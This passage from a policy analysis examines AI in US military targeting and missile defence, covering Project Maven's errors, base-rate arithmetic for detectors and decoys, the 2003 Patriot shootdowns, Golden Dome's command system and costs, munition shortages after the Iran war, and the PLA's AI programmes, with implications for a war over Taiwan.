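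AI's role is better documented in an earlier case. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reconstructs the episode from Manson's book and earlier interviews. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the mistake was treating it as hostile, which a detector cannot determine from a vehicle's shape.

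Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The investigation weakens the claim that AI has made American targeting safer. It does not establish that AI made targeting more dangerous, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified and the first Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that year.

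People make such errors without AI too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Lewis thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme that required deeper analysis of risks to civilians before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

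### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Searching for rare objects produces many false alarms, even when analysts are careful and databases are current. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects the size of a large vehicle, of which 100 are missile launchers. A hypothetical detector that finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 other objects would flag 95 launchers and 198 other objects. Only 32% of its 293 flags would be correct.

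In general, if *b* is the share of launchers among all objects (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is small, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if *f* is low. Developers can make the detector stricter to reduce false alarms, but it then misses more launchers. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 80%, four flags in five would be correct, but the detector would miss 20 launchers instead of five.

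A second sensor helps more. If a radar with the same error rates checks everything the camera flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the camera's, it confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers but only 4 of the 198 other objects. Of the remaining flags, 96% are then right. This is the best argument for a platform that combines many feeds.

However, it is hard to guarantee that the camera and radar make independent errors. If half of the camera's false alarms are lorries with the same length and outline as a launcher, the radar may misidentify all of them too. About 101 false alarms then remain, and the share of flags that are correct drops to 47%.

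An adversary can also produce such errors deliberately. Suppose it puts out 200 decoys that look like launchers to both sensors. Each sensor accepts 95% of them, so about 180 pass both checks, and accuracy is back to where it was with one sensor:

| Invented case | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Camera and independent radar | 90 | 4 | 96% |
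| Camera and radar that share half of the false alarms | 90 | 101 | 47% |
| Camera and independent radar, with 200 decoys | 90 | 184 | 33% |

An attacker who fired one missile at every flagged object would need 94 missiles without the decoys and about 274 with them to hit the same 90 launchers. The decoys have this effect only if they fool both the camera and the radar. A painted wooden launcher might deceive a camera, but if the radar mistook only 2% of such dummies for launchers, about four would be flagged. Good decoys need the right metal, heat and perhaps radio signals, which makes them more expensive, though they may still cost much less than the missiles fired at them.

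Human review can remove some of the remaining errors if analysts have time and the image contains a clue. But analysts cannot tell from an image of a closed DF-26 launcher whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead.

### Hiding against finding

It is unclear whether AI favours the side that searches or the side that hides. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 Australian defence paper, sums up AI's main military use in the near future as "find and fool". It describes machine learning as better and much faster than people at picking out objects from a cluttered background, but easy to deceive. Nets and foliage may no longer hide a vehicle from software that can examine every image of a region. But the software relies on cues it has learned, and an adversary who works out what they are can copy them to fool it.

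RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) asked whether deception might be AI's "killer app". The 2026 RAND study to which Burdette contributed also examines the contest between hiding and finding. Its preliminary advice is to use AI for deception and mass, which makes sense only if deception can still work against an opponent who searches with AI. This is a useful corrective to the idea that better sensors and software will make it impossible to hide on the battlefield.

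The advice also applies to American forces, which would have to hide aircraft and missile launchers on Pacific islands from Chinese satellites. AI could help them choose where to put decoys, or generate false radio traffic like that of a working headquarters. Larger numbers of real and fake objects help because they give the searching side more to check.

The contest then depends partly on which side adapts faster. During Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles at the time, with urgent fixes in between. A new type of Chinese decoy that appeared on the first day of an invasion could greatly affect the fighting within a week. American forces would have to discover that the targets were decoys, probably by wasting missiles on them, before developers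 could retrain the model.

### From Iran to the western Pacific

Some of the experience from Iran would carry over to a war with China. Thousands of people have now used Maven under wartime pressure, and its developers have learned which connections break and which screens confuse people. But the 13,000 targets listed by the White House include 2,000 command centres and 1,450 industrial sites, most of which presumably did not move. Defending Taiwan would depend more on finding ships and mobile launchers.

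The detected location of a moving target quickly goes out of date. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes about 67 minutes to cover 1,000 km, and in that time a transport ship sailing at 15 knots moves about 31 km. The missile therefore needs updates in flight or a sensor good enough to find the ship again. On land, a launcher that drives at 40 km/h for an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 km², although roads would narrow the search.

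A detector's flags may be more reliable for a defender at sea, where a larger share of the ships could be real targets. If an invasion had scared off most civilian traffic and 300 of the 500 ships left in the Taiwan Strait belonged to the Chinese fleet, the detector from the example would flag 285 of those 300 and four other ships, so almost 99% of its flags would be right. It would be harder to tell which ships carried troops, since China could send empty ones to draw fire.

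Images would also be harder to get. The PLA's air defences would keep many surveillance drones away from the Chinese coast, so Maven would rely more on satellites. China can jam satellite signals, and in 2007 it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, showing that it can attack some satellites directly. Losing a feed can also make the remaining flags less reliable. In the example above, losing the radar cuts the share of correct flags from 96% to 32%, while the camera continues to produce yellow boxes as before. An analyst used to reliable flags might not adjust in time.

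Distance adds to the difficulty. US staffs have recent experience of working under attack, because Iran has struck American forces throughout the war. But China could hit the bases in Japan and on Guam much harder, which would leave fewer aircraft close enough to strike newly detected targets. Beijing would also probably choose when the war began, so the United States would not have the preparation that went into its first 24 hours in Iran. American planners can still list Chinese ports and airfields in advance, but striking the mainland on the first day would be a far graver decision than sinking ships in the strait.

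The PLA has had nine months to study how the United States uses Maven. It can see what kinds of targets American forces hit and how quickly, and adapt its decoys and movements accordingly. It also knows that Maven alone now does the work of many older platforms, which makes its servers and data links attractive targets.

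## AI in missile and air defence

A search for missile launchers can last days, but once a missile has been fired, the defenders have minutes to respond. Missile defence therefore relied on automation decades before anyone proposed adding machine learning, and it has the longest record of automated systems firing at the wrong target.

### An interception, step by step

Suppose China fires a DF-26 at Guam, about 3,000 km away. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor, usually within about a minute, and send a warning with a rough direction. Radars then detect the missile as it climbs above their horizon. Tracking software combines the measurements into one path and calculates where the missile will land. If it is going to fall into the sea, the defenders can save their interceptors.

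Next, defenders have to distinguish the warhead from the objects travelling with it, a step known as discrimination. After the motor burns out, the warhead flies through space alongside the spent rocket stage, loose fragments and perhaps decoys. Without air resistance, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so the radar has to find other differences, such as size or spin. The atmosphere slows light decoys on the way down, but by then little time is left. The United States built a radar in Alaska for this task and first fielded it in late 2021. The radar did not track a target resembling an intercontinental missile in a live test until June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency’s long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025).

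The defenders then decide which battery fires, when, and how many interceptors it uses. An interceptor receives course corrections in flight until its own seeker finds the target. The main American interceptors for ballistic missiles destroy the warhead by colliding with it. Finally, the defenders use radar to check whether the target has broken up, and the battery fires again if it has not.

The time for all this varies greatly with the weapon. These are rough calculations for a radar 20 metres above the ground, a glide vehicle at a height of 40 km and a cruise missile at 50 metres:

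| Weapon | Whole flight | In view of a radar near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, China to the US mainland | about 30 minutes | over 10 minutes |
| DF-26, China to Guam | about 15 minutes | over 10 minutes |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle, 2,000 km at 2 km per second | about 17 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| Cruise missile, 3,000 km at 900 km/h | about 3 hours 20 minutes | about 3 minutes |

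Cruise missiles are far slower than ballistic missiles and glide vehicles, but defenders relying on ground radar have the least time to respond to them because they stay below the radar's horizon for almost the whole flight. A glide vehicle such as China's DF-17 flies lower than a ballistic missile and can turn, so the predicted point of impact keeps changing. Against both cruise missiles and glide vehicles, sensors on aircraft or satellites can give defenders more time than faster software can.

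### Old automation and new AI

Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air defence system, and Patriot, the Army's main ground-based one, both entered service in the 1980s. Both are rule-based: they compare an object's speed, height and course with stored criteria, check whether it answers an electronic query with a friendly code, and rank threats by urgency. Crews can switch either system to an automatic mode, in which it fires at anything that meets the criteria unless an operator stops it.

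The Army's plans for newer AI start with crews' routine work. Defense News reported in March 2025 that the Army would finish testing Guam's new defences first and turn to AI and autonomy for the US homeland after 2026. It would begin by listing what operators do at each terminal. Major General Frank Lozano, who oversaw the work, gave the example that people still check that a system's timing data matches satellite time (ExecutiveGov). The Army has also talked to the weapons company Anduril about adding AI to the fire-control software that links its radars and launchers.

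Other proposals go much further in reducing the human role. A contractor quoted by Defense One (2025) expects software that recommends intercepts to cut a crew from a dozen people to two. Those two would be "on the loop", able to stop the system, whereas today's crews are "in the loop" and approve each shot. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, thinks even that is too slow for massed attacks and that command systems for homeland defence must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

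Machine learning could probably help missile defence most with discrimination, which means telling warheads from decoys, because experts can't easily write rules for faint patterns in radar returns. But it needs examples to learn from, and American developers presumably have few recordings of Chinese warheads and decoys flying together.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its descent fitted the stored criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check with others. Believing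 they were under attack and with about a minute to decide, they fired.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the crew had made the launchers ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but friendly aircraft still made up two of the 11 targets. This is the same base-rate problem as in the search for launchers.

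Machine learning might have helped by weighing more evidence, such as planned flight routes, but it could also have made the error harder to correct. Investigators could identify the stored criteria that the Tornado had met, and engineers could change them, but a learned model may have no single rule to fix. Human approval did not prevent the first shootdown either, because the crew had little evidence besides the system's own label.

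Failing to fire can also kill. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes how an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, in January 2024 just as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was diving towards them. More automation might have saved the airliner, although the Tornado might have survived if there had been less. The right amount depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying and how much time there is to check, and both would change from hour to hour in a war over Taiwan.

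### What better software can buy

Suppose 50 warheads are approaching and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting its target. If the defenders fire two interceptors at every warhead, they use 100. Each warhead has a 30% × 30% = 9% chance of surviving, so on average 4.5 get through. If they instead fire one at each warhead, check the results and fire again only at the 15 survivors, the same 4.5 get through, but they use only 65 interceptors. In general, if each of *N* warheads faces up to *n* shots that hit with probability *p*, *N*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> get through.

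Faster software can give a crew time to check whether one interceptor has hit before firing another. Suppose a cruise missile comes into view 190 seconds before impact, an interceptor needs 60 seconds to reach it, and checking the result takes 15. If the crew takes 60 seconds to approve each shot, firing two interceptors with a check between them takes 255 seconds, so the crew has to fire both at once. If software cuts approval to 10 seconds, the same sequence takes 155 seconds, and the crew can wait to see whether the first shot hit.

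With only 40 interceptors, though, the defenders' best option is to fire each one at a different warhead. This destroys 28 warheads on average and lets 22 through, and better software for assigning the shots cannot improve on that average. Better tracking and guidance could raise the hit rate, but 10 warheads would get through even if every interceptor hit. Software can still choose which warheads to ignore, such as those heading for an empty taxiway rather than a fuel depot.

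Now add 50 decoys that the radar cannot tell from warheads. Firing, checking and firing again then takes 130 interceptors instead of 65, because half of them go to waste. Software that recognised every decoy would bring the number back to 65. But if it also dismissed 5% of the real warheads as decoys, 2.5 of them would arrive without anyone having fired at them:

| Invented case | Interceptors used | Warheads that get through |
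|---|---|---|
| Two shots at each of 50 warheads | 100 | 4.5 |
| Fire, check, fire again at survivors | 65 | 4.5 |
| Only 40 interceptors, 70% hit rate | 40 | 22 |
| Only 40 interceptors, 90% hit rate | 40 | 14 |
| 50 decoys added; fire, check, fire again | 130 | 4.5 |
| The same, with software that spots every decoy but dismisses 5% of warheads | 62 | 6.8 |

All these figures hold only if one miss does not make the next more likely. If the first interceptor missed because the track was wrong, a second one guided by the same track would probably miss too. A software error could affect every shot in this way, so it is much worse than a faulty motor in one interceptor.

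### Guam and the shortage of interceptors

Regional defence protects bases, ships and allies within reach of shorter-range missiles. Guam is US territory, but it depends on regional defences because the missiles that threaten it are mainly ones like the DF-26. The main American interceptors for regional defence are the land-based Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) and the Navy's SM-3 and SM-6. Patriot covers a small area, while THAAD has a longer range.

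*Theater Missile Defense Inventory* (Fein 2026), a study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, compares the stocks of these interceptors with China's missiles. If the United States fired three THAAD interceptors at each intermediate-range missile, 66 missiles would use up nearly all of the 200 interceptors that Fein estimates it has. China has 550 such missiles, so 66 is 12% of its stock. The calculation assumes that every American THAAD interceptor is on Guam.

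Fein calculates that the United States would need 5,525 THAAD interceptors and 19,370 of the newest Patriot interceptors to engage China's whole missile force. It has about 1,500 of that Patriot type. This is a worst case, in which every Chinese missile works and flies at a defended target. The United States is also far short of Fein's optimistic minimum of 1,394 THAAD and 7,082 Patriot interceptors, which assumes strikes on launchers in mainland China, help from warships and fewer shots at each missile.

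In Fein's model, changing the number of shots per missile lowers the need for THAAD interceptors by 43.5%, but the bases suffer more damage. Software that gave crews time to check between shots could avoid some of that damage. This may be the most useful near-term use of AI for Guam, but it would still leave a shortfall of thousands of interceptors.

The war with Iran has shown how quickly interceptor stocks can fall. By Fein's count, American and allied forces fired about 1,738 surface-to-air munitions at 565 ballistic and 57 cruise missiles in the first four days, or about 2.8 per missile. Iran's daily launches then dropped by roughly 90%, mainly because American and Israeli strikes had left it with fewer usable launchers. China has many more launchers, and they are better protected, so a similar drop would take much longer, if it happened at all.

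CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates that by the April ceasefire the United States may have used more than half of its pre-war stock of four key munitions. Rebuilding stocks of the seven munitions it examined would take one to four years. The United States had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023, and deliveries were due to resume by April 2027. After fighting resumed, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the stocks at under 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors. These figures differ from Fein's because the actual numbers are classified and analysts have to estimate them.

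Park calls the defence largely successful, with high interception rates, although some missiles got through and caused extensive damage to bases. The public record does not show how much AI contributed. The war also exposed a weakness that software cannot fix, because a battery without its radar has far less data for any software to work on. CSIS warns of the possible loss of several THAAD radars, of which the United States had received only 13.

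### Golden Dome and its command system

The US homeland has a separate defence, mainly a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, built to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country against missiles of all kinds, including those of China and Russia.

Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first aim in September 2026. By 2028 the programme is to connect existing systems into a defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes meant to kill US leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers.

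The command system comes first. In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*, Guetlein calls it a "glue layer" on top of the military's existing command systems. It would take data from any suitable radar or satellite and pass it to any suitable weapon, so that a Navy interceptor could fire on a target tracked by the Army. The nine companies building it as a consortium include Anduril and Palantir, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril, Palantir Help Advance Golden Dome Software*. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post also lists Aalyria, Scale AI, Swoop and the established arms makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

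By August 2026 the programme had held two large tests, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest distances the programme had tried (DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026)). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that in the first milestone test, which also used a directed-energy weapon, the system "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many incoming threats (The Debrief). In November another official said the command system had "passed with flying colors".

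The Pentagon has not published how many targets the tests used, how fast they flew, whether decoys accompanied them or what people had to approve. Without those details, the tests show that parts of the system can work together, but not how well it would work in a real attack. Test conditions also mattered in 1999, when the forerunner of today's homeland defence made its first successful intercept without using its own sensors or command system. Data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

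Guetlein has said that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. They want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel does for its automatic missile sirens. Mistakes would be more serious in missile defence, because a false engagement could destroy an airliner or a civilian rocket, while a false siren only sends people to a shelter. But they are right that officials should settle in advance who has the authority to increase automation. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 show what can happen when a system built for one kind of threat is used in very different conditions.

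Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that Golden Dome's command system could spread to American forces overseas. If it were extended to Guam, it would better connect the island's Army and Navy defences, but it would also expose them to any errors in the shared software.

As of November 2026, the Golden Dome programme was aiming for a first working capability in the summer of 2028. Its funding was less certain, since the Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million in the regular budget. Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The planned space-based interceptors were at an earlier stage. Twelve contractors had passed a first round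 of ground tests, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027.

### The Budget Office's estimate and the replies to it

The Pentagon had not released its design for the missile defence system the president ordered, so in May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) examined its own design for a system that might meet the order. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60% of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only about 10 missiles launched at nearly the same time.

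The number is so large because satellites keep moving, and an interceptor must already be close to the launch site to hit the missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes in which the motor burns. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's example of two shots at each of 10 missiles, which requires 20 interceptors within reach. Only about one in 390 interceptors would be in the right place. If the constellation grew in proportion, engaging an eleventh missile would take another 780 satellites, or about $17 billion at the office's price of $22 million each. The satellites would need replacing about every five years.

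The size of the constellation depends partly on how quickly the interceptors can launch. As a rough illustration, an interceptor that flies at 6 km per second can cover 1,080 km in 180 seconds. If a person takes 30 of those seconds to approve the launch, it can cover only 900 km. The area within its reach shrinks by about 31%, so the defenders would need about 44% more satellites to compensate. This creates strong financial pressure to take people out of the decision. However, most of the satellites would be on the wrong side of the Earth even if the decision were instant.

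The office's design also has three layers on the ground, including 180 long-range interceptors at three sites and 35 regional sites with THAAD, SM-6 and Patriot. These layers would let the defence check what the space layer missed and fire again. CBO concludes that the whole system could fully engage an attack by North Korea or a small one by China or Russia, but that a full-scale attack by either China or Russia would overwhelm it (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*).

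Guetlein replied that CBO was "not estimating what we're building". In Breaking Defense (2026), he says CBO took old technology and multiplied it across the country. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate*, he also said that homeland defence needs a different architecture from regional defence, and that CBO had not consulted the programme before publishing. The Pentagon has refused requests for briefings from CBO, as one of its directors said in August, so outsiders cannot check Guetlein's figure of $185 billion through 2035. His figure may be lower partly because CBO priced a defence against everything in the president's order, while Guetlein's first stage covers much less.

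Supporters also say that the technology is closer to ready than critics think. The journalist Aspen Pflughoeft quotes General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, as saying that many of the capabilities already exist. This is true of the radars and ground-based interceptors, but much less true of the space-based interceptors, which have yet to begin flight tests, or of the lasers and AI that Guetlein is counting on to lower the cost of each interception.

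Supporters' most persuasive argument is that a defence does not have to stop every missile to be useful. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, told senators that each new capability increases doubt in a potential attacker's mind. If Beijing threatened to fire three missiles at the United States unless it stayed out of a war over Taiwan, a defence that could probably stop three would weaken the threat. China could respond by threatening to fire 30, but an attack that large would carry a much greater risk of American retaliation. CBO is more cautious, noting that the strategic effect would depend on how capable an adversary believed the system to be, and that an adversary might respond by building more missiles.

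## Whether AI makes an attack on Taiwan less likely to succeed

The claim that AI helps deter China by denial rests on five premises:

1. A landing or blockade depends on ships, aircraft and supplies that American forces can find.
2. AI helps them find these targets and assign weapons to them faster.
3. Enough weapons, and enough ships and aircraft to launch them, survive to use the information.
4. Beijing recognises this.
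5. Beijing therefore holds back.

AI acts mainly on the second premise. Perfect targeting would not save Taiwan if the United States had nothing left to fire.

### Finding the fleet

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a war game of a Chinese landing on Taiwan, run 24 times at CSIS. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The outcome depended heavily on China's amphibious fleet. According to *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, a blog post about the game by Vermilion China, if the fleet can keep landing fresh troops, China will eventually overwhelm Taiwan, possibly in less than ten weeks. The fleet would have to cross the strait repeatedly, so the defenders would have many chances to find the same ships.

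China has prepared for this problem. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, notes that it has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles and developed equipment for landing forces without a port. The ferries give the defenders more ships to sink and more beaches to watch, though they don't hide the fleet.

AI's ability to find ships would matter less in a blockade, because Chinese coast guard cutters could stop tankers in plain view. American commanders could track every cutter and still not know whether Washington would let them fire on one. A CSIS report on blockade war games called energy the weakest element in Taiwan's resilience, according to Peck (2025), in *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns*. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so China might only need to scare off the tanker companies.

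Cyberattacks do not require a fleet. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the organisers of one exercise want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting a war. The denial argument therefore applies mainly to a landing, and making a landing harder could push Beijing towards other options.

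### What faster targeting is worth

Maven and the DASH tools have sped up American targeting and planning, but there are no public results from tests against Chinese jamming and decoys. The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that a fast kill chain can deny an attacker success. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, writes in its *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* that drones watching the front and correcting artillery fire have kept both Russia and Ukraine from mounting large mechanised offensives. But people still fly most of those drones by hand, so the war mainly shows the value of cheap sensors and accurate weapons. ISW also thinks that drone-corrected artillery would probably not be enough in a war over Taiwan, where drones would have to work with traditional weapons.

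The CSIS war game cannot show how much AI adds. Each turn covered three and a half days, which is too long to show the difference between planning an attack in one minute and planning it in 19. The designers could represent AI only by changing the rules, for example by giving missiles a better chance of hitting the right ship, and they would have to guess how much better.

A simple calculation shows what such an improvement could be worth. If *M* is the number of missiles fired, *a* the share aimed at real transports, *h* the share of those that hit and *k* the number of hits needed to sink a ship, the defenders sink *Mah*/*k* ships. In the invented cases below, 40% of well-aimed missiles hit, each ship takes two hits, and sinking 150 ships stops the landing:

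| Invented case | Missiles fired | Share aimed at real transports | Ships sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 60% | 120 |
| With AI | 1,000 | 90% | 180 |
| With AI, a third of the missiles gone | 667 | 90% | 120 |
| The same, with half the launchers destroyed | 333 | 90% | 60 |
| With AI and all missiles, but a disrupted network | 1,000 | 30% | 60 |

In this calculation, AI turns defeat into victory, but losing a third of the missiles cancels the whole gain. AI also helps a country that cannot build missiles quickly, because it can get more out of its stock by wasting fewer of them.

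### Missile stocks after the war with Iran

One version of the CSIS game, which Army Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022) describes, began with the United States distracted by another crisis and short of some weapons it needed. The war with Iran has made that scenario look realistic. The figures below come from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* and from Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, published in May 2026:

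| Weapon | Used against Iran | Return to pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines | over 1,000, about a third of the stock | late 2030 |
| JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile | over 1,100, about a third | several months to a year |
| PrSM, a ground-launched ballistic missile | about half of a small stock | several months to a year |
| LRASM, Maritime Strike Tomahawk and Naval Strike Missile, all anti-ship missiles | few or none | largely unaffected |

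The difference between Tomahawk and JASSM comes from earlier orders. The Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, compared with nearly 500 JASSMs. It has asked for 785 Tomahawks in its 2027 budget, but the first will not arrive until March 2030. Japan's order of 400 may also arrive late, because the Pentagon wants to refill its own stocks first.

The war barely used the anti-ship missiles that would matter most against a landing, so it has directly weakened the defence of Taiwan less than the totals suggest. However, stocks of these missiles were already too small, and CSIS expects them to shrink rapidly in a war with China. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick similarly told a House committee that, based on an exercise they had run, the United States would run out of its preferred munitions in the early days of the war.

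The war did more to deplete the weapons that would protect the launchers. Tomahawks and JASSMs can hit the airfields and radars that support Chinese attacks, and the shortage of interceptors leaves American bases more exposed. The United States still has plenty of JDAMs, guided bombs as precise as a Tomahawk, but aircraft have to fly over enemy territory to drop them. The shortage of expensive missiles that crews can fire from out of reach therefore forces them closer.

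These dates may slip if President Trump resumes the war against Iran, a step he was considering in November. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), published on 10 November, described some stocks as in good shape and a few as critically short. More money would not fix the shortages quickly, because missiles arrive two to four years after the Pentagon signs a contract. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published nine days later, also found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan for linking production to its needs and no office in charge of the effort.

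### Launchers and cheap drones

A missile also needs a surviving ship, aircraft or launcher to fire it. In a war game run by the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that argues for a larger Air Force, Chinese missile strikes on bases would have destroyed more American aircraft than air combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. Both American teams moved some aircraft out of reach, but those aircraft could then fly fewer missions, so the teams had to attack in "pulses" instead of continuously.

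Attacking in pulses reduces the value of fast targeting. If software finds a transport within a minute but the next bombers arrive six hours later, the ship may already have crossed the strait and unloaded. Warships have a similar problem when they need to reload, which the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* lists as one of five critical weaknesses. Submarines and bombers flying from distant bases are harder to destroy, and Pettyjohn and colleagues consider both a particular American advantage.

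Cheap drones could help fill the gaps. In June 2024 Admiral Paparo told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay a Chinese invasion for a month while other forces arrived. *Hellscape* (2026) recommends a similar approach for Taiwan itself, whose existing "porcupine" strategy of small, survivable weapons has significant shortcomings. These plans would rely more on AI than conventional missile strikes do. Thousands of drones cannot each have a pilot, and jamming would cut many of their radio links, so the drones would have to recognise ships on their own.

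The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered only hundreds. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that traditional weapons alone cannot provide enough combat power within two years to defeat an attack on Taiwan, so it wants large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports that experts do not expect such weapons to solve the munitions shortage immediately.

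In the invented example, 2,000 drones with the same 90% targeting, a 10% chance of hitting and four hits needed per ship would sink another 45 ships. That would raise the depleted force's total from 120 ships sunk to 165, enough to stop the landing. But many cheap drones have a short range, so they would have to be in Taiwan or on nearby islands before the war began. China can also use drones in large numbers, and it makes more cheap ones than anyone else.

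### The PLA's own AI

Chinese leaders divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives the PLA modern machines, and informatisation connects them through networks. "Intelligentization", the current priority, uses AI to help commanders make decisions and to automate weapons.

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many are for ways to find American ships and submarines by combining data from several kinds of sensor. One is for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for quick experiments. The requests don't show what the PLA already has, and the collection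 leaves out classified projects.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, examined Chinese military journals and newspapers for RAND. Officers of an air defence brigade describe a system that publishes targets in real time, compares the available weapons and assigns the strikes itself. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones. But Wang and colleagues found only concepts for faster decisions and cooperating swarms in PLA publications, and no evidence of concrete applications.

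PLA writers openly acknowledge that the PLA lacks combat data for AI, especially from underwater and from complex air battles. They also worry about hallucinations, hidden backdoors and officers who don't understand AI. Some expect AI to change the fog of war without removing it. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", among them officers who cannot assess a situation or make decisions on their own. AI could help these officers, but they are also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

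Outside analysts differ in emphasis. ISW (2026), in *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics*, sees institutional inertia in the PLA that Taiwan could exploit. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, describe how China uses the war in Ukraine as a military laboratory and applies the lessons to its training and equipment. Both may be right if the PLA spots new ideas quickly but is slow to change how its officers work.

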